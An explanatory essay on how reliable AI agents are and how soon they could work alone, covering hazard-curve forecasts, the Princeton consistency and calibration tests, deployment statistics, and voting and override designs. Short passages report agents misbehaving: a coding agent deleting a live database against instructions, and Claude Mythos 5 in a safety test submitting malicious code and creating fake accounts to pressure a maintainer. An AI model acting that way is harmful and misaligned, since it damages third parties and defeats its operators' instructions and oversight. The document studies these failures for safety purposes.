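The number *s* stretches or shrinks the whole curve, and *k* sets how the hazard changes over time. If *k* is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve matches Ord's. If *k* is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does with ageing, and if *k* is below 1, it falls. Hamilton found a *k* below 1 for every AI model, with most values near 0.6, and a *k* of about 0.37 for people. Newer models had better values of *s*, but *k* had hardly changed.

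A falling hazard helps with long tasks, because an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. It hurts on short ones. If failures cluster near the start, cutting a task from an hour to a minute leaves much of the risk in place. The Weibull version of the horizon formula is

*T*ₚ/*T*₅₀ = (ln(1/*p*)/ln 2)^(1/*k*).

With *k* at 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon, so the agent with the 12-hour horizon reaches 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person up to 37 seconds. Going from 50% to 99% reliability on tasks of the same length then takes 10.2 doublings of the horizon, or 5.9 years if each doubling takes seven months and 3.6 years if each takes 4.3 months.

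The evidence that the hazard falls *during* a task is indirect, because METR's scores show whether an agent passed, not when it failed. Ord pointed out in the first essay that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would give the same pattern even if each kind had its own constant hazard, because the hard ones produce most of the early failures. GPT-5's record, with a third of tasks always passed and a third always failed, looks much like such a mixture. If that is the explanation, a narrow job with similar cases could follow the constant-hazard curve and reach each further nine sooner. No one has published the data to check this for a job like drug dosing.

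Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic one (strictly a log-logistic, since it uses the logarithm of task length). The logistic curve fitted slightly better, but the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. That difference is 4.3 doublings, so using the Weibull curve puts the 99% date a year and a half later at the faster pace and two and a half years later at the slower. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seems more plausible before considering the data, but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

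### From one error in ten to one in a million

The same formulas give the time between the refund agent reaching its limit and the dosing agent reaching its own, if the two jobs take a person equally long and agents are equally good at both.

| Improvement in success rate | Constant hazard, 7-month doubling | Constant hazard, 4.3-month doubling | Weibull (*k* = 0.6), 7-month doubling | Weibull (*k* = 0.6), 4.3-month doubling |
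|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 99% | 3.6 years | 2.2 years | 5.9 years | 3.6 years |
| 50% to 99.9% | 5.5 years | 3.4 years | 9.2 years | 5.6 years |
| Each further nine | 1.9 years | 1.2 years | 3.2 years | 2.0 years |
| 90% to 99.9999% | 9.7 years | 6.0 years | 16.2 years | 10.0 years |

At the pace since 2023, going from a 10% limit to one in a million takes six years on one curve and ten on the other. With the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026, it takes five years on the first curve and a little over eight on the second.

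These years start when the refund agent meets its limit, which may already have happened. On the Weibull curve, an agent that correctly does a five-minute human job 90% of the time has a 50% horizon of about 1 hour 55 minutes. OpenAI's o3, which METR first measured in April 2025, has a horizon of two hours, so the dosing agent would follow in about 2035. On the constant-hazard curve, the same job requires a 50% horizon of only 33 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed that by early 2025, so the dosing agent would follow in about 2030 or 2031. Both dates rest on treating refunds and doses as if they were METR's software tasks, so they illustrate the arithmetic but are poor forecasts for pharmacies.

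### The march of nines

In Karpathy's march of nines, which draws on his experience with cars, every nine takes equal work. He guessed that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years or so there, which is roughly two years per nine. That is close to the Weibull figure at the recent pace.

The two agree in form because, if the hazard rate halves at regular intervals, failures on a short task of fixed length fall by the same fraction each year, so each nine takes as long as the last. Karpathy's rule is about work, though, and the time a fixed amount of work takes depends on who does it and how fast. AI systems now do some of the research that improves AI systems. A November 2026 METR study, mentioned by Newsroom America, suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. If research ran at twice the pace that produced the 4.3-month figure, six years would shrink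 to three and ten to five.

A pace that keeps rising would have a larger effect. If agents' rate of improvement doubled every two years, the six-year step would take about 3.2 years and the ten-year step about 4.3. Most of the gap between the two curves would disappear, because the extra nines would come when progress was fastest.

Each nine might also take more work than the last. To study a hundred failures, engineers need about a thousand runs of an agent that fails one time in ten, but a hundred million runs of one that fails one time in a million. The flight software that Butler and Finelli discussed had the same problem. Wide use helps, since a million customers a day will produce failures faster than any laboratory. Engineers can collect a refund agent's failures while shoppers use it, but they can't collect a dosing agent's failures from patients unless someone checks the doses first.

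### Does the fall in OpenAI's loss mean faster nines?

In November 2026, OpenAI published figures that could mean a much faster pace. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), released the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

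There is little reason to think that nines will also come seven times as fast, which would cut the six-year step to about ten months. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In that period, METR's estimate of OpenAI's horizon rose about sixtyfold, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5. Agents evidently improved for years without much help from pretraining. Much of the gain came from later training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that the loss does not measure that stage.

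The break in the trend may not last either. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once, putting two years of research into a single model around March 2026. Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Two broader measures of capability, ECI and MCI, show no such break. As a possible reason, METR researchers hypothesised on 5 December that models differ in how well they use a longer output, which a test of text prediction would miss (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

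Even a lasting fall in the loss would not show how often a model makes rare errors, because the loss is an average over a great deal of text, most of it routine. A model could become much better at predicting ordinary code and still confuse milligrams with micrograms once in 10,000 prescriptions.

### Software tasks and other work

METR chose tasks with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Real work is usually messier, and in the original paper agents did much worse on the less structured tasks. The November 2026 update included some work that calls for judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

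In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared the horizons that people extrapolate from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI saw in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every 4.3 months, closing a gap of that size would take nearly two years.

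If horizons in real work are always a thirty-third of the benchmark figure, the refund agent and the dosing agent each arrive two years later, and the lag between them stays the same. Slower growth in real-work horizons would lengthen the lag. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If real-work horizons double half as often as METR's, the six- and ten-year steps become twelve and twenty years.

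The method may not work at all in other fields, because the time a person needs for a task may be a poor guide to whether an agent will succeed. A dosing decision, for example, may take a pharmacist thirty seconds but be difficult because it depends on what the pharmacist knows about the patient. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excluded data from its main analysis if human time predicted agents' success too poorly. In the fields it could measure, it found similar exponential growth but very different horizons.

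Even for software, the time a task takes a human is an uneven measure of how hard it is for an AI model. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for a model hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and the lag formula treats them as equal. Shortening tasks within the 2-to-30-minute range also does little to raise reliability. An agent that fails 3% of half-hour tasks is unlikely to reach 99% success on five-minute tasks, because those are nearly as hard for it.

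### Beyond the measured range

METR publishes horizons for success rates up to 80%, which is 0.7 of a nine, but the dosing agent needs six nines. For the agent with a 12-hour horizon, the constant-hazard formula predicts a one-in-a-million failure rate on tasks that take a person a sixteenth of a second. The Weibull curve predicts that rate on tasks that take eight millionths of a second. No one can time a person on tasks that short, so no one can test the formulas directly at that failure rate.

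Both curves also assume that the failure rate approaches zero as tasks get shorter. METR found that agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and that these few failures strongly affect the results. When METR counted Opus 4.6 as passing every task under 15 minutes, the curve could drop more steeply. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

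METR therefore tried a curve that never rises above 99.5%, a limit loosely inspired by research showing that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. This capped curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fit about as well as the Weibull curve did. If the capped curve is right, there is no 99.9% horizon. An agent could go from day-long tasks to year-long tasks and still fail one trivial task in 200, so engineers would have to reduce careless errors separately to reach the third nine. METR's trend contains almost no information about how fast they are doing so, since a 0.5% failure floor has little effect on a horizon at 50% or 80%.

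All these calculations also count every failure equally, although the dosing agent's limit covers only harmful errors. An agent fails a METR task whether it runs out of time or deletes the wrong files. If 99 of every 100 dosing failures are harmless, because the agent stops and calls a pharmacist or proposes a dose so odd that the pump rejects it, a total failure rate of one in 10,000 is enough. If the refund agent's limit stays at one failure in ten, the gap shrinks from five nines to three. In years, it shrinks from six to 3.6 on the constant-hazard curve and from ten to six on the Weibull. This reduction depends on the agent recognising the cases it can't handle, which a pass-or-fail score on software tasks does not measure.

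## How reliable are today's agents, and where do they already work alone?

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested whether agents recognise the cases they can't handle, and measured other aspects of reliability that an average success rate leaves out. They concluded that 24 months of rapid gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability.

### The Princeton tests

The Princeton team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model worked as an agent on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer-service desk, where the agent talks to customers, changes their bookings and issues refunds. Earlier researchers had found mistakes, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline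 tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The team then varied the conditions by rewording each task's instructions in five ways that kept the meaning, making tools fail at random 20% of the time, and changing the names and formats of the data that the tools returned. When an agent finished a task, the team asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another AI model, GPT-4o, read the records of the attempts and noted any rules the agents broke.

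### Getting the same result twice

Consistency is how far an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If it succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts at one task, its score for that task is

(2*p* − 1)².

Suppose a customer is entitled to a refund and makes the same request five times. An agent that pays three times and refuses twice has a *p* of 0.6, so it scores (1.2 − 1)², or 0.04. Paying four times would score 0.36. Paying all five times would score 1, and so would refusing all five, because the score measures only whether the agent repeats itself. An agent that decided by coin toss would average 0.2 over five attempts, so a score near 0.2 is not evidence of consistency.

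The score separates agents that have the same success rate but fail in different ways, like the two dosing agents that were each right 99% of the time. An agent that always passes the same 60 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 40 scores 1, while one with a 60% chance of passing each task scores far lower.

Consistency was modest at best in all 15 models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both sets of tasks. Agents often failed a task they solved on another attempt, even though the team had switched off the models' deliberate randomness wherever the providers allowed it. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about an earlier draft, gave a consistency range of 30% to 75% for 14 models. The team has since corrected a mistake in the draft's consistency calculation, so that range may be out of date.

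When agents repeated a task, they tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that a larger model has more ways to do a task, so its attempts vary more.

### Coping with changed conditions

Robustness is the share of an agent's success rate that remains when conditions change. If an agent passes 80% of tasks with the original instructions and 60% with reworded ones, its robustness is 60/80, or 0.75.

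Most models coped well with broken tools and reformatted data. Rewording a request without changing its meaning, such as writing "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", caused more trouble. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA.

The team's explanation is that only a few actions make sense at a customer-service desk, so a slight misreading does limited damage. On the open web, the same misreading can lead an agent to run a different search, and its later steps build on the mistake. If that is right, agents should be more reliable at narrow jobs, whatever the stakes. A dosing agent that can only choose a drug and an amount has fewer ways to go wrong than a research assistant with a web browser, though its mistakes do far more harm.

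### Knowing when to ask for help

Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on, say, 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident on tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all.

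For an agent that works alone, discrimination matters more. Suppose an agent gets 50 refunds wrong in every 1,000, and the shop passes the 200 the agent is least sure of to staff. Those 200 include all 50 mistakes if the agent has perfect discrimination, but only about ten if it has none, in which case it still gets 5% of the remaining 800 wrong.

Calibration improved clearly over the two years, especially in Claude models, although most models were still badly overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination hardly changed on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. It generally improved on τ-bench, but most models' confidence was still no better than chance at identifying their mistakes. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

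Most of these models could not recognise their failures at an airline desk, which is a concern for the dosing agent because it needs to call a pharmacist before it makes a harmful error. The test was crude, because the team only asked each agent for a number at the end. Developers can also have a second model judge the work or train a separate program to predict failures, and either might work better.

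### Breaking the rules

The Princeton team defines safety as how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm that does. On τ-bench, the agent had to check each customer's identity, get the amounts right, make no unauthorised changes and resist customers who tried to persuade it to break the airline's policy. Recent models broke these rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation in every model was a wrong charge or refund.

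The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and the average severity of violations. Severity runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for the worst. An agent that commits a minor violation in four tasks out of 100 scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a violation of the worst kind in one task out of 100. The difference between these agents would matter to a hospital, though it might not to a shop. Severity is also capped at 1, so a deleted database and a death would count the same.

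The team's overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They left safety out because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. Over the 24 months, the score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both.

These tests show how agents fail, but they are too small to establish very low failure rates. With five attempts at each of 26 tasks, there are 130 trials, so by the 3/*n* rule even a perfect record would show only that the failure rate is below about 2.3%. That would be enough for a refund agent with a failure limit of 10%, but that bound is far too high for a dosing agent.

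The results also depend on how the tests were set up. Including the faulty τ-bench tasks made agents look less safe and less predictable than they were. The team gave the models one standard set of tools and instructions for each benchmark, and did not test commercial products such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Better software around the same model could change its scores.

### Does enough ability make reliability automatic?

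Rabanser and colleagues accept that greater capability alone would be enough if it produced an agent that never failed. Such an agent would be perfectly consistent, and it could be certain of every answer and be right. But they consider this case nearly irrelevant in practice, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder tests as the models improve.

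The higher an agent's average success rate, the less inconsistent it can be. An agent with an average success rate of *a* must have an average consistency score of at least (2*a* − 1)². At 60% success, that minimum is only 0.04, so accuracy barely constrains consistency. The minimum rises to 0.64 at 90% success and 0.96 at 99%. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time must therefore be highly consistent, but it may still be unable to tell which one case in a hundred it is getting wrong.

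Their point about harder tests is weaker. Refund requests are about as hard this year as last year, so an agent could become nearly perfect at refunds while still failing researchers' new tests, which a shop would have no reason to care about.

In high-stakes work, the pattern of failures matters until reliability is well above 99%. Rabanser and colleagues wrote in their blog post that autonomous high-stakes work requires 99.9% to 99.999% reliability, and they doubted that agents built on language models were on track to reach it. They acknowledged that a straight line through their early results would reach 100% in three years, but rejected that forecast because, like Karpathy, they expect each additional nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, to be about as hard as the last.

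The newest models in the published study are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It does not include Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5, GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra, so its results don't show whether reliability is still improving slowly.

### What the builders of agents report

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked agent developers how they keep their agents under control. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams, whose agents had from hundreds to millions of users, and surveyed 306 practitioners. Their main survey results come from the 86 responses about agents in production or pilot use.

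Of these deployed agents, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, but ten steps can be enough to finish a task. The refund agent needs only about four to settle a claim, so it could pay every refund before anyone reviewed it.

In interviews, teams said they often deploy agents inside their own organisation first, because mistakes do less harm there and staff are on hand to catch them. In the survey, 52% of deployed agents mainly served a company's own employees, and 40% served outside customers. Even the agents that serve outsiders usually assist an expert, who checks the final output. One team's agent, for example, helps clinicians prepare requests for insurance approval.

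Builders named reliability as their biggest difficulty. They mostly handled it by keeping the agent's job simple, and some gave up capability in exchange for control. A more capable model does not automatically make an agent more reliable, and a few builders kept old models running because a newer one would have broken a system built around the old one's behavior.

The sample leans towards the researchers' professional contacts, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Many of those teams used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, which are well over a year old, so builders may give their agents more freedom today.

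### What the agents' own records show

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by Anthropic customers' agents. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

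Claude itself classified the calls and had no information on whether someone checked the work later, so the share that no one reviews may be smaller than the remaining 27%. The sample also over-represents long jobs with many small actions, which are typical of programming.

The company has a fuller record of Claude Code, its programming agent, because it can follow a whole session. By default, Claude Code asks permission for each action. New users turn off all these requests in roughly 20% of sessions, and users who have run 750 sessions turn them off in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn runs from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Many users evidently move from approving each action to watching and stepping in, so a session without approvals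 is often still supervised.

Most turns are short, and the median is about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to more than 45 minutes in January 2026, then shortened a little as many new users arrived. The growth was smooth, though it should have jumped with each better model if people gave agents more freedom as soon as they were good enough. Anthropic, which sells the product, concludes that its models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them.

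### Success rates inside OpenAI

One person can't watch everything several agents do. By October 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days, or about 46 hours, per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The researchers therefore have to judge much of that work by its results.

Those results are mixed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates for research tasks that agents completed without human help:

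| Task | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | not given | 79% (August–October 2026) |
| Writing code that runs models for users | not given | 25% (August–October 2026) |

Researchers may have changed the tasks they gave the agents, so better models may not explain the whole rise. Within one company, agents are about three times as likely to succeed at one kind of work as at another, so a single reliability figure for "AI agents" would mislead anyone planning a particular job.

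A failure in these figures can mean only that a researcher had to correct the agent halfway through. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one such intervention.

Researchers value these agents despite their low success rates. Alongside the November figures, EconoTimes reported that the median researcher in a survey would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents. An agent that fails half the time can still save days if a person checks its work and a failed attempt does little harm. The Rundown AI reports that the same researchers complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgment. Heavy use of an agent is therefore weak evidence that it can work unsupervised.

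### Which jobs keep a reviewer

The Anthropic researchers also had Claude score the risk and autonomy of each tool call from 1 to 10, then averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. A high autonomy score means that the agent seems to act independently and not on explicit instructions. Some of the groups at the extremes were:

| Action | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that computer systems are running | 1.1 | 8.0 |
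| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Watching email for urgent messages | 1.7 | 7.5 |
| Trading cryptocurrency | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Putting bug fixes into live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Planting disguised backdoors to steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |

Apart from the backdoors, the riskier jobs have less autonomy. But this trade-off looks stronger than it is because Anthropic listed groups that were extreme in either risk or autonomy, which leaves out jobs that are low in both. Across all the groups, few combined high risk with high autonomy, but few were risky to begin with. Some of the actions also may not have been real. Anthropic believes many of the attempts to steal data were tests, and it could not tell whether the agents' trades went through.

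System checks, reminders, inbox monitoring and the sorting of customer requests seem closest to running without review. Errors in these jobs usually do little harm and are easy to fix. People more often stay involved when an agent changes live software, handles medical information or produces work for outside customers. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic's own engineers let Claude diagnose, repair and test a broken data pipeline, but Claude then asks an engineer whether to put the fix into use, which is when a mistake would start to cause harm.

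The harm errors can cause does not explain the whole pattern. People were involved in 87% of the sampled tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% for highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Complex work is hardly less risky, but it has many more steps, so approving every step takes more of a person's time. More expensive checks raise the break-even error rate, as they did when only a specialist could review a dose. Experienced users may also bring the harder tasks, and they generally give agents more freedom.

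Agents make up some of the difference themselves by stopping to ask questions. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. That is more encouraging than the confidence scores on τ-bench, because it suggests that an agent can respond to difficulty while it works. However, Anthropic could not show that Claude stopped at the right moments, and stopping to ask would not make a dosing agent safer if it did so only for the easy patients.

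Programming is the most common use of agents, partly because programmers can test code before they release it and restore an earlier version if it fails. Those protections don't apply when an agent can change a live system directly. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Whether a coding agent's work is lower-consequence therefore depends on which systems its owner lets it change.

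In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5 with open internet access and some safety filters off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). No one was harmed, but in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

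## Can a dependable system be built from an undependable model?

At the pace METR has measured since 2023, improving a model from 99% to 99.9999% reliability would take roughly five to eight years. A hospital might not have to wait that long if engineers could build a dependable dosing system around a model that is only 99% reliable. They could run the model several times and take a vote, have it pass doubtful cases to a person, or add a simple controller that overrides it when it gets close to danger.

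### Taking a vote

Suppose a hospital runs its dosing agent three times for each patient and uses the majority's dose. If each run fails with probability *p*, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two runs fail is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

With *p* at 1%, this comes to about 0.03%. Five runs reduce the error rate to about one in 100,000, and seven to about one in three million. In theory, seven runs of a model with a 1% error rate meet the dosing agent's limit of one in a million, but use seven times the computing power.

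The voting arithmetic holds only if the model is right more often than wrong on *each* patient, not just on average. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) includes a proof that if one wrong answer to a question is more likely than the right one, adding votes makes failure more certain. An agent that misjudges every patient with damaged kidneys will misjudge such a patient in all seven votes. Voting therefore helps most when an agent is inconsistent, and it can't correct mistakes the agent always repeats.

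### A million steps without an error

The most striking success of voting so far is in solving a puzzle, the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports doing this with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a stopover and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). A model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong has practically no chance of finishing without a mistake.

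The researchers made a separate request to the model for every move. Each request contained only the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model had to return the next move and the new position. A program discarded any answer that was badly formatted or very long, because excessive length usually means the model has become confused. The program repeated the request until one answer had come back three more times than any other.

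If the model is right with probability *p*, and there is only one rival answer, a lead of *k* votes picks the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

With *p* at 99.9% and *k* at 3, each step has about a one-in-a-billion chance of error, so all million steps should succeed about 99.9% of the time. The system solved the puzzle without error. The necessary lead, *k*, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks remain affordable.

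The puzzle suited this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model never had to plan. The steps were all alike, and the current position gave the model all the information it needed. Each step had one exact answer, so a program could count matching votes. The researchers could also work out the right answers beforehand and use them to measure the model's error rate. The errors were close to random. When the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 steps, it never got the same step wrong both times.

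Few jobs are like this. Two good replies to an angry customer will not match word for word, and a patient's chart may leave out a crucial fact. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let the model decide how to split up multiplication problems. With enough votes, it solved all the five-digit problems and 95% of the six-digit ones, but these problems also have exact answers.

Even in the puzzle, one step took 18 votes to settle. In examples of wrong answers to that step, the model had read a stack of disks from the wrong end. Meyerson and colleagues warn that a single step with an unusually high error rate can ruin a long task.

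### When the errors are shared

Suppose that a tenth of the dosing agent's failures have a cause that affects all three runs, such as a misleading entry in the patient's chart. Each run still fails 1% of the time, but all three fail together 0.1% of the time. The other failures produce a wrong majority about 0.02% of the time, so the majority is wrong about 0.12% of the time in total, four times as often as with independent runs.

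Extra runs can remove the 0.02% error rate that comes from independent failures, but not the 0.1% that comes from failures shared across runs, so voting can reduce this agent's error rate by at most a factor of ten. To get from one error in 100 to one in a million by voting alone, no more than one failure in 10,000 could be shared.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor, and ran all the programs on a million random inputs. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. On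 two inputs, eight programs failed together. Several students had made the same subtle mistakes in geometry.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from several companies. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the entrance test. On 429 of the million inputs, at least two of these programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many used the wrong circle in a geometric test, a mistake that appeared across several agents and all three programming languages. Only the programs written by OpenAI's Codex had no failures.

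Voting still helped. Out of a million inputs, a single program failed on 387 on average, and a group of three failed on 131. That threefold improvement adds about half a nine of reliability. If the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed on less than one input. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports another test, on 224 programming problems. Groups of three or five programs got a little over 40% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when one model wrote the whole group.

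Combining models from different companies prevents fewer errors than one might hope, because the models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, which weakens the case that voting will work better as models improve.

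*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. No vote among them could therefore score above 94.8%. The 5.2% figure comes from only 17 problems, so the true share could be from 3% to 8%.

The same difficulty arises when a second model checks the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If each accepts a fraction *p* of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the shared error rate is

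*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

In one of the study's tests, pairs of models from different families had an average correlation of 0.26. If each model's error rate *p* is 1%, the two share an error about 0.27% of the time, compared with 0.01% if they were independent. The second model, acting as a checker, therefore catches roughly three-quarters of the first model's errors, a gain of just over half a nine. The models in the study had error rates far above 1%, and no one knows whether the correlation would be the same for models that seldom fail.

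### Declining when unsure

An agent can also lower its error rate by handling fewer cases. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) calls the share of questions that a model answers its coverage, and the error rate among those answers its risk. Suppose the dosing agent would get 100 of 10,000 doses wrong, and that it is usually less confident about those:

| Doses the agent sets alone | Wrong doses among them | Error rate |
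|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| The 9,500 it is surest of | 30 | 0.32% |
| The 8,000 it is surest of | 8 | 0.1% |

This agent sends a pharmacist the fifth of its cases it is least confident about, which cuts its error rate from 1% across all cases to 0.1% on the ones it keeps. If its confidence were unrelated to its errors, the error rate on the cases it keeps would still be 1%.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should decline a case by weighing how bad an error would be against how bad it would be to decline. His rule applies the break-even rate to one case at a time. The dosing agent should hand over any patient for whom its chance of a fatal error is above one in a million. To follow that rule, it would have to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-100,000 risk. Most of the models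 that Rabanser and colleagues tested at an airline desk could not even pick out their own mistakes better than chance.

How well a model can judge its own answers varies with the subject. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested this with small models. On a set of science questions, judging its own answers let one model answer 46% of the questions while keeping its error rate at 10%, compared with only 1% when it used a cruder measure of confidence. The same method barely helped on questions that play on popular misconceptions, because a model that has absorbed a misconception is unlikely to judge it wrong.

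Disagreement between models is another possible signal. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority answer was right 72% of the time. All nine agreed on a third of the items, and on those they were right 91% of the time. Declining the rest would cut the error rate from 28% to 9%. If the models' errors had been independent, their unanimous answers would have been right 99.99% of the time. "Right" here means matching the majority of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the errors are debatable.

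Hospitals could use this design to read chest X-rays. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* describes a program that could pick out half of the normal X-rays while remaining very sensitive to urgent findings. Radiologists would read the rest. Only 29% of the X-rays were normal, so the program would reduce radiologists' work by about 15%. The reduction could be larger in screening, where between 80% and 99% of X-rays show no disease, according to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*.

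### Overriding the agent

Engineers can instead leave the AI model unreliable and limit what it can do. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies one such design to neural networks. In the Simplex architecture, a capable but untrusted controller normally runs the machine, and a simple controller that engineers have verified serves as a backup. A monitor checks many times a second whether the backup could still keep the machine safe if the untrusted controller ran it for another moment. If not, the backup takes over.

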